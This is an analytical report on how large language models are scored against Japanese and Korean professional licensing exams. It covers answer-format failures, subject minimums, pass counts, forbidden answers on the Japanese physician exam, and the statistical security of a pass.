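The paper's title gives most of the credit to self-verification, but this added only 2.4 points for the model that passed, though that was enough for it to pass. The marking has to be exact when the margin is this small, and one of Shin's worked examples is marked inconsistently. Two models gave the same answer, with two of the three judgments wrong, but one received 0 points and the other 1. The stated rule gives 0 to both. This could be a misprint, and neither model was the one that passed, but a single point is more than half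 of the average margin.

Shin's result is a convincing pass of the multiple-choice paper, on a benchmark that stays much closer to the original exam than most. The abstract describes this as passing the Japanese bar exam, but the exam also has an essay section, which the model did not take.

### Prompt language and unreadable answers

Human candidates fill in an answer sheet, but a model produces text, so a program has to find the answer in it. Hong and colleagues asked models to reason step by step and end with a line giving the word "Answer", a colon and a letter. Their program then searched each response for that pattern. It may miss a correct letter that the model puts elsewhere.

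This probably happened with Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. It scored 58.1% on KMMLU-Pro with English instructions but only 28.7% with Korean ones. The questions were in Korean both times. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model from the same family, dropped from 68.1% to 57.2%. Of the 11 models that Hong and colleagues tested with both English and Korean instructions, seven changed by less than 1.3 points.

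The Llama 4 models wrote "The best answer is" instead of the required ending, even when the instructions were in Korean. For Korean prompts, the program searched for the Korean word for "correct answer", so it couldn't match the English phrase. A more flexible search also accepted a letter followed by a bracket, but this could pick up an option the model had discussed but not chosen.

If Llama 4 Scout was equally good under both prompts and every unreadable answer counted as wrong, about half of its answers would have to be unreadable to produce the drop. Hong and colleagues don't report how many were unreadable, so we can't separate the effects of format and ability exactly. But the model is unlikely to have lost its legal and medical knowledge, since it could read the Korean questions well enough to score 58.1%. For their main results, the researchers used whichever language gave each of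 these models the higher average. That is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but it may overstate how well a model would serve someone who writes to it in Korean.

KokushiMD-10 has more extreme cases. Six of the 33 models that Liu and colleagues tested in text-only mode got no questions right in any of the 50 exams. The paper doesn't explain why. Lack of knowledge can't be the reason, because someone guessing on 1,000 five-option questions would have about a 1 in $10^{97}$ chance of getting them all wrong.

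Several models scored just above zero, probably because Liu and colleagues had told every model to give only the formatted answer, which suits reasoning models badly. QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, averaged 2.4 points on the physician exam, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size from the same company, averaged 353.4. Among models that can process images, QVQ-72B-preview got 0.4 points and Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct got 371.4. A later version of QwQ scored 63.9% on KMMLU-Pro, where Hong and colleagues let it reason first.

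GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, averaged 11.4 points on the same physician exam, less than half the score of Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Yet GPT-3.5 answered more than half of the questions correctly in Kasagga and colleagues' pooled medical results. The near-zero scores in KokushiMD-10 almost certainly reflect the answer format or a technical fault. Liu and colleagues count 21 of the 33 models as failing every exam, but for at least the six with no correct answers, we can't tell from this whether they knew enough to pass.

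Xun and colleagues count refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and missing responses as wrong, mainly because a model could otherwise raise its accuracy by declining to answer hard questions. This rule also avoids the problem in the Indian accountancy study, which counted only attempted questions.

The rule makes sense for refusals but less so for server errors. If the connection fails, the model had no chance to answer, and the tester should ask again. Unreadable answers fall between these two cases. Human candidates also lose points for filling in an answer sheet incorrectly, but they know the sheet well and rarely make that mistake on half of the questions. A model that writes the correct option in an unexpected sentence has shown the same professional knowledge as one that follows the template.

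Questions with several correct options are especially vulnerable to scoring problems. They make up 22% of JMed48k's evaluation set and 47% of its pharmacy questions. The scoring program accepts a list such as 2 and 4 in the required data format, but it doesn't extract both options from an ordinary sentence. It also gives no credit for getting only one of two options right. When the official exam gives partial credit for such answers, as the Japanese bar exam does for linked judgments, a benchmark that gives none is stricter than the real exam.

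The simplest safeguard is to report the number of unreadable answers and calculate the score twice, counting them all as wrong and then all as right. If the pass mark is 60%, a model with 54% correct and 3% unreadable answers fails either way. A model with 57% correct and 5% unreadable could pass or fail depending on what it wrote, so a person has to read those answers.

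## Scoring by subject, and how a high average can fail

Each subject $s$ carries a share $w_s$ of the points, and the model's score in it is $a_s$, both expressed as fractions. To pass, the model needs a weighted average $\sum_s w_s a_s$ of at least the pass mark $c$, and a score $a_s$ in every subject of at least that subject's minimum $m_s$.

Suppose an exam has five equal subjects, a pass mark of 60% and a minimum of 40% in each subject.

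| | Subject scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95, 95, 95, 95, 35 | 83.0 | Fail |
| Model B | 65, 62, 60, 64, 61 | 62.4 | Pass |

Model A is far better in four subjects but fails the exam because of the fifth. If that subject has 20 items, Model A would have passed with one more correct answer.

The weights matter when subjects differ in length. Suppose a model scores 65% on an 80-item subject and 45% on a 20-item one. It has 61 of the 100 items right, but the mean of its two subject scores is 55%. With a pass mark of 60%, it passes if the official rule counts total points and fails if the rule weights subjects equally.

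To check subject minimums, the tester also has to know which subject each item belongs to, so it is worth keeping the subject labels when converting the exam paper into a benchmark.

### The highest average that can fail

To find the highest average that can still fail, imagine a model that answers everything correctly outside one subject and falls just short of the minimum inside it. Its average is just below

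$$(1-w_s) + w_s m_s = 1 - w_s(1-m_s).$$

If every subject has the same minimum, a model can fail with the highest average by missing the minimum in the smallest subject, because a low score there lowers the average least. With five equal subjects and a 40% minimum, a failing model's average can approach 1 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%. This limit rises to 94% if the smallest subject carries 10% of the points, and to 97% if it carries 5%.

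Since a candidate can't get a fraction of an item right, the exact limit is usually a little lower. Suppose an exam has $N$ items of equal value, its smallest subject has $n$ items, and a candidate must get $k$ of them right to reach that subject's minimum. The highest failing score is then $N - n + k - 1$.

To pass the 295-item Korean nursing exam, candidates needed at least 177 correct answers overall and at least 8 of the 20 law items. A candidate who missed 13 law items and nothing else would fail with 282, or 95.6%, the highest possible failing score. Any score from 177 to 282 could therefore be a pass or a fail, depending on where the mistakes were.

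On an exam like this, a reader can therefore tell from the total score whether a model passed only if that score is very high or very low. For most models that score between 60% and 95%, accuracy alone isn't enough to tell.

### The Korean pharmacist exam

If law makes up 20 of the 350 items on the Korean pharmacist exam, a candidate can answer 337 items correctly (96.3%) and still fail, because 13 wrong answers in law would put them below that subject's minimum. KMMLU-Pro includes 271 pharmacist questions. If all 20 law questions are among them, a model can answer 258 correctly (95.2%) and still fail.

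Hong and colleagues report that o3-mini, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick all scored above 85% on the pharmacist questions but failed the exam because they missed the minimum in law. Some much weaker models passed. Phi-4 and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 each passed exactly one of the benchmark's 14 exams, which must have been the pharmacist exam because neither scored high enough to pass any of the others.

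| Model | Correct, of 271 | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 243 | 89.7% | Fail |
| o3-mini | 241 | 88.9% | Fail |
| Phi-4 | 197 | 72.7% | Pass |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | 168 | 62.0% | Pass |

*Counts calculated from the percentages in Hong and colleagues.*

o3-mini made only 30 mistakes. With 20 law questions, at least 13 of those mistakes must have been in law, whereas an even spread would put about two there. A gap that large is very unlikely to be bad luck. The model knew most of what the exam asked about drugs and very little of what it asked about Korean law.

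The verdicts are correct under the official rule, and a human candidate with o3-mini's answers would also fail. But they don't mean that Qwen3-1.7B is the better pharmacist. It got 103 questions wrong, and a weak model may reach the minimum in such a short subject partly by luck. The fail means that o3-mini has a gap the regulator considers disqualifying. Scores in the pharmacology subjects are a better way to compare the two models' knowledge of pharmacology.

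### Results for 14 Korean licences

Across the whole KMMLU-Pro benchmark, OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.09%, but passed only 10 of the 14 exams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12, more than any other model, with a slightly lower accuracy of 77.70%. It had "thinking" turned on, which means that it reasons at length before answering. No model passed the exams for judicial scriveners or accountants. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are more useful for showing how pass rules work than for judging current AI.

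A model can fail one of these exams in three ways:

- Its average on the exam is below 60%, although its accuracy over the whole benchmark is higher.
- Its average is high enough, but it misses the minimum in at least one subject.
- It scores below the 54.22% cut-off that the benchmark uses for lawyers.

Hong and colleagues report each model's accuracy on each exam and its pass count, which is enough to work out how often each kind of failure occurred. If a model reached 60% on an exam and still failed, it must have missed a subject minimum. Every failure on the judicial scrivener exam is also due to a missed subject minimum, because the benchmark sets no other condition for that exam.

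| Model | Accuracy | Exams passed | Average below 60% | Subject minimum missed | Below lawyer cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.1% | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 77.7% | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.5% | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| o3 | 73.6% | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.3% | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
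| Grok 3 beta | 68.4% | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 68.2% | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.1% | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

*The ten most accurate models. Causes of failure worked out from the exam scores and pass counts in Hong and colleagues.*

Subject minimums account for 35 of the 59 failures. The true number may be higher, since a model that averaged below 60% may also have missed a minimum. The calculation treats a model's average on an exam as the share of items it answered correctly, so weighting the subjects differently could change how a few close results are classified, such as DeepSeek R1's 60.5% on the tax accountant exam.

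Models failed 15 times because their average on the exam was too low. GPT-4.1 scored 73% on the whole benchmark but 59.2% on the tax accountant exam, two correct answers short of the pass mark. Overall accuracy can be high despite such results, partly because 1,205 of the 2,822 questions are in medicine, where most models do best. o1 scored between 83% and 97% on the five medical exams but below 55% on the exams for lawyers and judicial scriveners.

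Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking scored 78.8% on the accountancy exam, almost 19 points above the pass mark, but failed because it fell below the minimum in at least one subject. On the judicial scrivener exam, a model with exactly 40% in every subject would pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking scored 55.6% and failed, so its scores must have varied widely between subjects.

When every model scores below a subject minimum on the same exam, the tester should read the questions in that subject before drawing conclusions. The models may all lack the same knowledge, but a table missing from the questions or a mislabelled subject would produce the same pattern. A wrong answer key is less likely, because the answers come from official documents.

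Average accuracy only roughly predicts how many exams a model passes. Grok 3 beta and Llama 4 Maverick differ by 0.3 points in accuracy but by three exams in passes. GPT-4.1 passed as many exams as o1, although its accuracy was 5 points lower. Qwen3-14B scored 53.0% and passed three exams without thinking, but scored 60.2% and passed only two with it.

### Balance as an explanation for Claude's lead

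Hong and colleagues say that balanced competence across subjects is important, because o1 had the higher accuracy but Claude had more passes. Their scores for each licence can be used to check this claim.

| Licence | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial scrivener | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| Lawyer | 49.3% | 56.0% |
| Labour attorney | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Patent attorney | 65.1% | 74.3% |
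| Accountant | 75.5% | 78.9% |
| Tax accountant | 67.2% | 70.2% |
| Customs broker | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Damage adjuster | 78.3% | 70.0% |
| Appraiser | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Doctor of Korean medicine | 83.3% | 76.4% |
| Dentist | 88.4% | 84.1% |
| Pharmacist | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| Herbal pharmacist | 95.5% | 93.0% |
| Physician | 96.7% | 92.7% |

*Scores from Hong and colleagues.*

Claude failed only the judicial scrivener and accountant exams. o1 failed those two, the lawyer exam and one more.

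Claude passed the lawyer exam and o1 failed it mainly because of their total scores, not their balance across subjects. Claude got 84 of the 150 questions right and o1 got 74, while the cut-off works out at 82. Claude would have failed with three fewer correct answers. The cut-off is also doubtful, because it comes from an exam in which most of the points are for written papers. Without the lawyer exam, Claude's lead over o1 shrinks to 11 passes against 10.

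The remaining difference does fit the explanation. o1 scored at least 65% on every exam except those for lawyers and judicial scriveners, so its additional failure must come from a missed subject minimum. But this is only one exam, and a question or two in one short subject may have decided the result. Claude without thinking passed 10 exams, the same number as o1, and missed just as many subject minimums. If Claude were generally more balanced across subjects, we would expect that version to show at least some of the advantage.

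The table suggests a simpler reason why o1 could have higher accuracy but fewer passes. o1 did better on all five medical exams, by up to 7 points, but Claude also passed all five. o1's extra correct answers there therefore raised its accuracy without earning it any passes that Claude lacked. Claude did better on six of the nine other exams, where passes were harder to get. The medical exams also have many questions, so they weigh heavily in overall accuracy. If each exam counts equally, o1's lead falls from 0.4 points to 0.1.

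### Why local law is a common weak point

Many professional exams include some law, so models can have trouble with it even on exams for non-legal professions. The rules on who may dispense a drug, for example, depend on national law, unlike the facts about which drugs interact. One question in KMMLU-Pro's accountancy exam is about how an unlisted company can split its shares under the Korean Commercial Act. The correct answer is that it needs a special resolution at a shareholders' meeting. A model could do well on accounting questions and still get this wrong.

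Hong and colleagues tested whether models struggle with local knowledge or with the Korean language. They compared four models on KMMLU-Pro and on the Korean part of MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of a widely used English benchmark. Both sets of questions are in Korean, but the translated law questions are largely about American law. From MMMLU, they used subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge for medicine, and professional law, jurisprudence and international law for law.

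The models' scores on the two benchmarks were fairly close in medicine but much further apart in law. Poor Korean skills can't easily explain this, because they should affect medical questions too. A good score on translated law questions is therefore weak evidence that a model knows Korean law.

The comparison is limited because the two sets of law questions may also differ in difficulty. Korean professional exams go into more detail than a general test of jurisprudence needs to. The Korean nursing results suggest that law can be hard for human candidates too.

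A comparison of two models also supports the explanation that models lack local knowledge. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, and Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are the same size and had similar accuracy without thinking (60.0% and 58.9%). EXAONE did better on all four law exams, by 4 to 8 points, but didn't beat Qwen on any of the five medical exams. Training on more Korean text would produce this pattern, although the two models also differ in other ways. LG's research lab led the work on KMMLU-Pro, so a similar result on someone else's benchmark would be more convincing.

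Reasoning also helps less with law than with some other subjects. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek V3. It scored 69.2% on the customs broker exam, where V3 scored 47.8%, and 60.5% on the tax accountant exam, where V3 scored 42.4%. On the lawyer exam, it scored 38.0%, only 2 points more than V3.

In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues varied how much text Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could generate while reasoning. Overall accuracy rose with the limit, but scores on the judicial scrivener exam hardly changed. Longer reasoning can help a model work through a tax calculation, but not deduce a registration deadline it never learned. Gains on the herbal pharmacist exam were equally small, probably because both models already did well on it.

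The Indian accountancy results are consistent with this, since every model failed the indirect tax paper, which depends heavily on national rules. A tester who expects a model to fail some subjects should therefore check law and regulation first, and take particular care not to lose any of those questions when rebuilding the exam.

### What a pass count hides

A model with high average accuracy can still fail a subject. Pass counts can also hide large differences in knowledge, because once a model is above the pass mark and the subject minimums, further correct answers don't change its result. The Japanese health exams in JMed48k are a clear example because their pass marks are far below the best models' scores.

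| Model | Average accuracy | Exams passed, of 55 | Dentist | Orthoptist | Public health nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 55 | 81.6% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 53 | 68.4% | 73.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 55 | 69.6% | 72.8% | 84.0% |

*From Xun and colleagues. Accuracies calculated by combining their results for questions with and without images.*

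Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both passed every exam, so their pass counts don't show that Flash made more than twice as many mistakes. On the exam for orthoptists, who treat disorders of eye movement, Flash got 27% of the questions wrong and Pro got 10% wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher average than Flash but passed two fewer exams. It did better than Flash in seven of the 11 professions, including public health nursing, where it was 5 points ahead. Flash was already far above the pass mark in that subject, so Claude's additional correct answers didn't earn it any more passes. In dentistry, Claude was slightly behind Flash and averaged only 3.4 points above the median pass mark of 65%. Since the pass mark changes from year to year, the two failures were probably in dentistry.

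The 55 exams cover 11 professions over five years, so they aren't independent tests. A model with one serious weakness could fail the same profession's exam five times. The pass count also leaves out the physician exam's condition on essential questions, so a model counted as passing all 55 may not have met every official requirement.

Liu and colleagues come closer to the full rules in KokushiMD-10, where they describe applying the official criteria for each exam. Of the 33 models they tested on text alone, 12 passed at least one of the 50 exams, as did 6 of the 11 models they tested with images. GPT-4o passed 70% of the exams. The number of exams each model passed is much more informative than these counts, which group a model with a single pass together with GPT-4o.

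KokushiMD-10 and JMed48k apply different conditions, and KokushiMD-10's strict answer format may have lowered some models' scores. The difference between GPT-4o's 70% and a perfect record on JMed48k therefore can't be attributed solely to progress between model generations.

Pass counts have the clear advantage of putting exams with different scales into a common unit. Liu and colleagues report points instead of percentages, and GPT-4o's averages range from 109 in public health nursing to 508 in pharmacy. They note that pharmacy produced the highest scores, but its exam has many more points to earn. The two averages can't be compared without knowing each exam's maximum, whereas a pass means much the same thing in both professions.

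A tester can keep most of the information by reporting how far the model was from the decisive threshold. For a conjunctive rule, the margin is the smallest distance between any score and its requirement:

$$\text{margin} = \min\Big(\sum_s w_s a_s - c,\ \ \min_s\,(a_s - m_s)\Big).$$

The model passes if the margin is zero or positive. In the example with five equal subjects, Model A is 23 points above the pass mark but 5 points below the minimum in its worst subject, so its margin is −5. Model B's margin is 2.4 because its total is 2.4 points above the pass mark and each subject score is further above its minimum. The margins show that both results were close, which neither the averages nor the verdicts do.

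The margin has to be reported with the pass condition it comes from. A margin of five percentage points is one question in a 20-item subject but about 15 questions on a 295-item exam, so it can be much less secure in a short subject than in the total.

### Scores for newer models

When other people reuse a benchmark, they can easily leave out the pass counts. Wizwand's *Knowledge on KMMLU-Pro*, a leaderboard with results from January 2026, lists one score for each of seven models but no pass counts.

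| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct 2507 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 70.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 67.9 |
| K-EXAONE, without reasoning | 63.5 |
| A.X K1 | 60.3 |
| EXAONE 4.0, without reasoning | 60.0 |

*From Wizwand.*

At least three of these scores are for models with reasoning turned off, so they probably understate what those models can do. In the original study, EXAONE 4.0 32B gained almost 8 points from reasoning, and its pass count rose from three to six.

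The scores are also a poor guide to how many exams the models would pass. In Hong and colleagues' results, the models that scored within 3 points of 70.9% passed from 4 to 10 of the 14 exams. Qwen3-235B Instruct 2507 could be near either end of that range.

LG AI Research developed both K-EXAONE and the benchmark. Its *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 236 billion parameters, which uses 23 billion at a time, and reports performance comparable to that of open models of similar size. K-EXAONE scores 3.5 points higher than EXAONE 4.0 on the leaderboard. It could pass several more exams if the extra correct answers are in subjects where EXAONE 4.0 fell just short, or no more if they are in medicine, where models already do well.

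Developers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the number of correct answers and total items for every subject. Readers can then apply the official rule themselves, or a different rule if the authorities change it. Readers of the Indian accountancy study could apply the official rule using its appendix.

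## Essential questions and forbidden answers

The Japanese physician exam has conditions on essential questions and dangerous answers as well as an ordinary pass mark. A model could get 95% of the questions right and still fail if four of its mistakes were dangerous answers.

### The three conditions

The exam has 400 questions in six sections. Two of these sections, B and E, contain the 100 essential questions. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2025), in *Results of the 119th National Medical Licensing Examination*, candidates that year had to meet three conditions:

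- at least 160 of 200 points on the essential questions, where general questions are worth 1 point and clinical questions 3
- at least 221 of 300 points on the other general and clinical questions, which are worth 1 point each
- forbidden options chosen in no more than three questions

A forbidden option is an answer choice that experts consider so dangerous or improper that a physician must avoid it. *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* (Kasai, Kasai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of removing the womb of a patient who wants children when another treatment would work.

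The pass mark for essential questions is always 80%, but the mark for the other questions changes every year. It was 209 of 300 in 2021, 230 in 2024 and 221 in 2025, so a candidate with 225 points would have met it in 2025 but not in 2024. *Trends in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* describes the exam's grading as partly relative. The pass rates fit this description, because they stayed between 91.4% and 92.4% from 2020 to 2026 (Obunsha, 2026, *2026 Physician Exam Pass Rate Is 91.6%*) while the mark moved by as much as 21 points.

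Like the physician exam, the pharmacist exam has a limit on forbidden options. In 2026, candidates could choose them in no more than two questions.

The ministry publishes the questions and answers, but its results announcement doesn't list the forbidden options. Researchers have to find the labels elsewhere, and their counts differ. Kasai and colleagues count between 26 and 40 forbidden options a year. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) report in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* that about ten questions contain them. Both counts can be right only if these questions have around three forbidden options each.

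### Early results for GPT-4

Kasai and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the exams from 2018 to 2023. They gave it the text of every question but no images, because the version they used couldn't process them. GPT-4 reached both pass marks in all six years, sometimes by a single point. It got 161 points on the essential questions in 2018, when the pass mark was 160, and 221 on the others in 2023, when the pass mark was 220.

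In *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination*, Tanaka, Nakata and colleagues (2024) also tested GPT-4 on the 2023 exam. They first used the 2022 exam to develop their prompts, which had the model translate each question into plain English before answering. On the 262 questions without images, GPT-4 scored 82.7% on the essential questions (pass mark 80.0%) and 77.2% on the rest (pass mark 74.6%). Two more mistakes on essential clinical questions would have put it below 80%.

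That result leaves out a third of the exam. When Tanaka and colleagues gave GPT-4 the text of all 395 scored questions, it scored below the pass mark on both parts.

| 2023 exam, all scored questions | Essential, of 200 | Others, of 295 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to pass | 160 | 220 |
| GPT-4, Kasai and colleagues | 170 | 221 |
| GPT-4, Tanaka and colleagues | 157 | 216 |

The two teams gave GPT-4 the same exam without images and got opposite results. Kasai and colleagues asked the questions in Japanese and included three solved examples, so the prompts may explain the difference. The teams may also have used different versions of GPT-4. Whatever the reason, the claim that GPT-4 passed the Japanese physician exam is less secure than either paper alone suggests.

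### How often models choose forbidden options

Kasai and colleagues also counted how many forbidden options each model chose. The labels identifying these options appear to come from commercial exam preparation books, which supplied the team's other data about the questions. No labels were available for 2023.

One question describes a 75-year-old man with terminal lung cancer who is in severe pain at home and asks the doctor to let him die that day. The correct response is to ask him why he feels that way. ChatGPT chose the answer of helping him die immediately and stated that Japanese law recognises euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan. In a question about a pregnant woman with high blood sugar, it chose oral diabetes drugs, which the exam treats as forbidden because of the risks to the fetus.

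| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden options in the exam | 33 | 40 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 151 | – |
| Chosen by GPT-3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 23 | about 22 |
| Chosen by ChatGPT | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | about 17 |
| Chosen by GPT-4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | about 9 |

*Counts from Kasai and colleagues. The last column is an estimate from their scores.*

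The last column shows how many forbidden options each model would have chosen if its mistakes had been spread evenly over all the wrong answers. Five exams of 400 questions, with four wrong options per question, have about 8,000 wrong options, of which 151 (1.9%) are forbidden. GPT-4 made roughly 460 mistakes, so it would have chosen about 9 forbidden options (1.9% of 460). This is approximate because some questions have more than one correct option and the number of mistakes on essential questions has to be estimated from points.

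GPT-3 chose forbidden options about as often as chance would predict, so the number of forbidden choices adds little information beyond its accuracy. GPT-4 chose far fewer. It seems to have avoided the most dangerous answers even when it was wrong, which its accuracy alone would not have shown.

However, the limit never changed whether a model passed. GPT-3 exceeded it in four of the five years and ChatGPT in one, but both scored well below the pass marks every year.

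Newer models make very few mistakes. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues gave GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the 2019 and 2025 exams, this time with images. All four passed both exams under the official scoring rules. They lost fewer than 10 points on the essential questions and scored around 290 on the others, while a Japanese exam preparation school put the student average in 2025 at about 230.

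None of the four models chose a forbidden option. This is reassuring but limited evidence of caution. The models made 117 mistakes in total, and at the rate of 1.9% we would expect only about two to be forbidden options. Models with no tendency to avoid dangerous answers could easily have chosen none. The article also doesn't explain how the researchers identified the forbidden options.

In *The Advanced Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Detecting Contraindicated Options*, Yano, Ohashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could answer 15 text-only questions from the 2019 to 2024 exams and also identify the forbidden option in each. In Japanese, GPT-4 answered 12 correctly and identified the forbidden option in 11. OpenAI's o1 answered all 15 correctly but identified the forbidden option in only 13, so it gave the right answer to two questions without recognising which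 alternative the exam forbids. A doctor who asks a model whether a planned treatment is safe needs it to recognise the danger. Fifteen questions with one response to each are too few to show much about which model is better at this.

### What the large benchmarks can reproduce

For the physician exam, Xun and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on all questions with that year's pass mark for the non-essential questions. They leave out the 80% condition on essential questions because JMed48k doesn't label which questions are essential.

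A tester could recover part of this condition. Each record in JMed48k includes the section letter, and the essential questions are all in sections B and E. The number of points per question is still missing, but 100 questions worth 200 points must consist of 50 general and 50 clinical questions. If a model gets $e$ of the essential questions wrong, with $e$ no higher than 50, its score is between

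$$200 - 3e \quad\text{and}\quad 200 - e.$$

A model with up to 13 mistakes therefore always reaches 160 points, and one with more than 40 always misses it. With 14 to 40 mistakes, the result depends on how many are in clinical questions. These limits shift slightly when the ministry withdraws an essential question. In 2022, for example, most candidates needed 158 of 197 points.

The missing condition is unlikely to matter for the best models. GPT-5 averaged about 15 mistakes a year on the entire physician exam, so it would fail only if nearly all of them were in essential clinical questions. The condition matters more for a model like Qwen3.5 9B, whose accuracy of 76.1% is above the median pass mark of 73.7% but below the 80% needed on essential questions.

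JMed48k has no field for forbidden options, so researchers can't use it to apply the limit on choosing them in the physician or pharmacist exams. IgakuQA is a better starting point for the 2018 to 2022 physician exams because Kasai and colleagues released their exam data and model outputs.

In KokushiMD-10, Liu and colleagues mention both the 80% condition and the forbidden options. They say choosing a forbidden option means automatic failure, which is stricter than the official limit of three questions. But they define a pass as a score that meets the official threshold, so forbidden options don't appear to affect their results.

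The published scores don't show whether a model met the 80% condition on essential questions, because they combine both parts of the exam. GPT-4o's average of 433 is higher than the number of questions, so the total must include extra points for essential clinical questions. In 2025, a candidate with 160 essential points and 221 other points would have passed with a total of 381, while one with 150 and 240 would have failed with 390.

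### Scoring mistakes by their danger

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a model loses as much for getting a public health statistic wrong as for recommending a treatment that could kill the patient. Giving the essential questions more weight corrects for this only partly, because the weight depends on the question and not on which wrong answer the model chooses. A model loses 3 points for any wrong answer to an essential clinical question, whether the mistake would be harmless or fatal.

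One alternative is to count each dangerous mistake as $k$ harmless ones. A model with $h$ harmless and $d$ dangerous mistakes then has a weighted total of

$$h + kd.$$

Suppose Model C and Model D each answer 100 questions. Model C makes one mistake, which would seriously harm the patient, and Model D makes ten harmless ones. Their accuracies are 99% and 90%. If a dangerous mistake counts as much as $k$ harmless ones, their weighted totals are $k$ and 10, so Model D is safer when $k$ is above 10. A weight that high seems reasonable when the harm is death or permanent injury.

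If another physician decides that one of Model D's ten mistakes is as dangerous as Model C's, Model D's total becomes $9 + k$. That is worse than Model C's total for any value of $k$, so changing one label reverses the ranking.

Disagreements like this are likely because the labels depend on expert judgment and sometimes on national law. Euthanasia, for example, is forbidden in Japan but legal under certain conditions in the Netherlands. A list of forbidden options can also miss dangerous mistakes. Tanaka and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended breathing into a paper bag for hyperventilation, an old remedy that can make some patients with lung disease worse. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues found that newer models confused left and right on X-rays and CT scans. An exam might count either mistake as an ordinary wrong answer, but in a hospital, confusing left and right could lead to treatment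 on the wrong side of the body.

The small number of questions is a further problem. If an exam has ten questions with forbidden options and a model has a 20% chance of choosing a forbidden option on each, it will stay within the limit of three about 88% of the time. Few people would want a doctor who made the forbidden choice in a fifth of such cases. The limit can catch a very dangerous candidate, but staying within it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

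There is still a strong case for checking which mistakes are dangerous, especially now that the best models make so few. It is better to report dangerous mistakes alongside the official result than to combine the two in one weighted score, since readers may disagree about the weight $k$. A tester should also combine several years of exams and say where the labels came from.

A tester may not need a list of forbidden options for the best models. The four models that Liu, Okuhara and colleagues tested each made between 22 and 35 mistakes over two exams, few enough for a physician to read them all. A physician and a medical student reviewed those mistakes and grouped them by cause, such as misreading an image or choosing too many options. Two physicians could instead rate how much harm each answer would do, without knowing which model gave it, and publish their ratings and any disagreements.

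## Estimating how secure a pass is

A model that scores 61% on an exam with a pass mark of 60% has passed that paper, but it is much less certain to pass next year's paper, or even the same paper tomorrow. Most readers take "the model passed" as a claim about the model and not about one set of answers, so a tester needs to estimate how easily the model could have failed.

A model that passes once could fail on another attempt. An exam contains only a sample of the questions the examiners might have set, and a model can be lucky or unlucky in that sample. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Exams vary in difficulty from year to year too, which matters most when the pass mark is fixed.

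The effects of items and runs can be separated. Suppose a model answers item $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$ in any one run, and the average of these probabilities over all the items examiners might set is $p$. If an exam has $n$ randomly chosen items of equal value, the variance of the number of correct answers (the square of its standard deviation) is

$$n\,p(1-p) = n\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + n\,\mathrm{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,].$$

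The first term on the right comes from the choice of items and the second from differences between runs. Averaging a model's score over $R$ runs divides only the second term by $R$. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1 and the second term is zero, but the total is the same as for any other model with the same $p$. Switching off the randomness in a model's answers therefore makes its result repeatable without making a pass more secure.

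### Why short subjects decide results

This error is much larger in a short subject than on a long exam. If a model's true level is 60%, its score on a 295-item exam should fall within about 6 percentage points of that level 95% of the time. If its true level in a 20-item subject is 50%, the margin is about 22 points.

The table shows what this means for a subject minimum of 40%, or 8 correct answers out of 20, assuming the items are independent.

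| Chance of answering each item correctly | Clears one subject | Clears all of five subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 7% |
| 45% | 75% | 23% |
| 50% | 87% | 49% |
| 55% | 94% | 74% |
| 60% | 98% | 90% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 99% |

A model with a true accuracy of 50% in every subject, 10 points above the minimum, has an 87% chance of clearing any one subject but only a $0.868^5$, or about 49%, chance of clearing all five. A conjunctive rule magnifies error because each extra condition is another chance to fail by bad luck.

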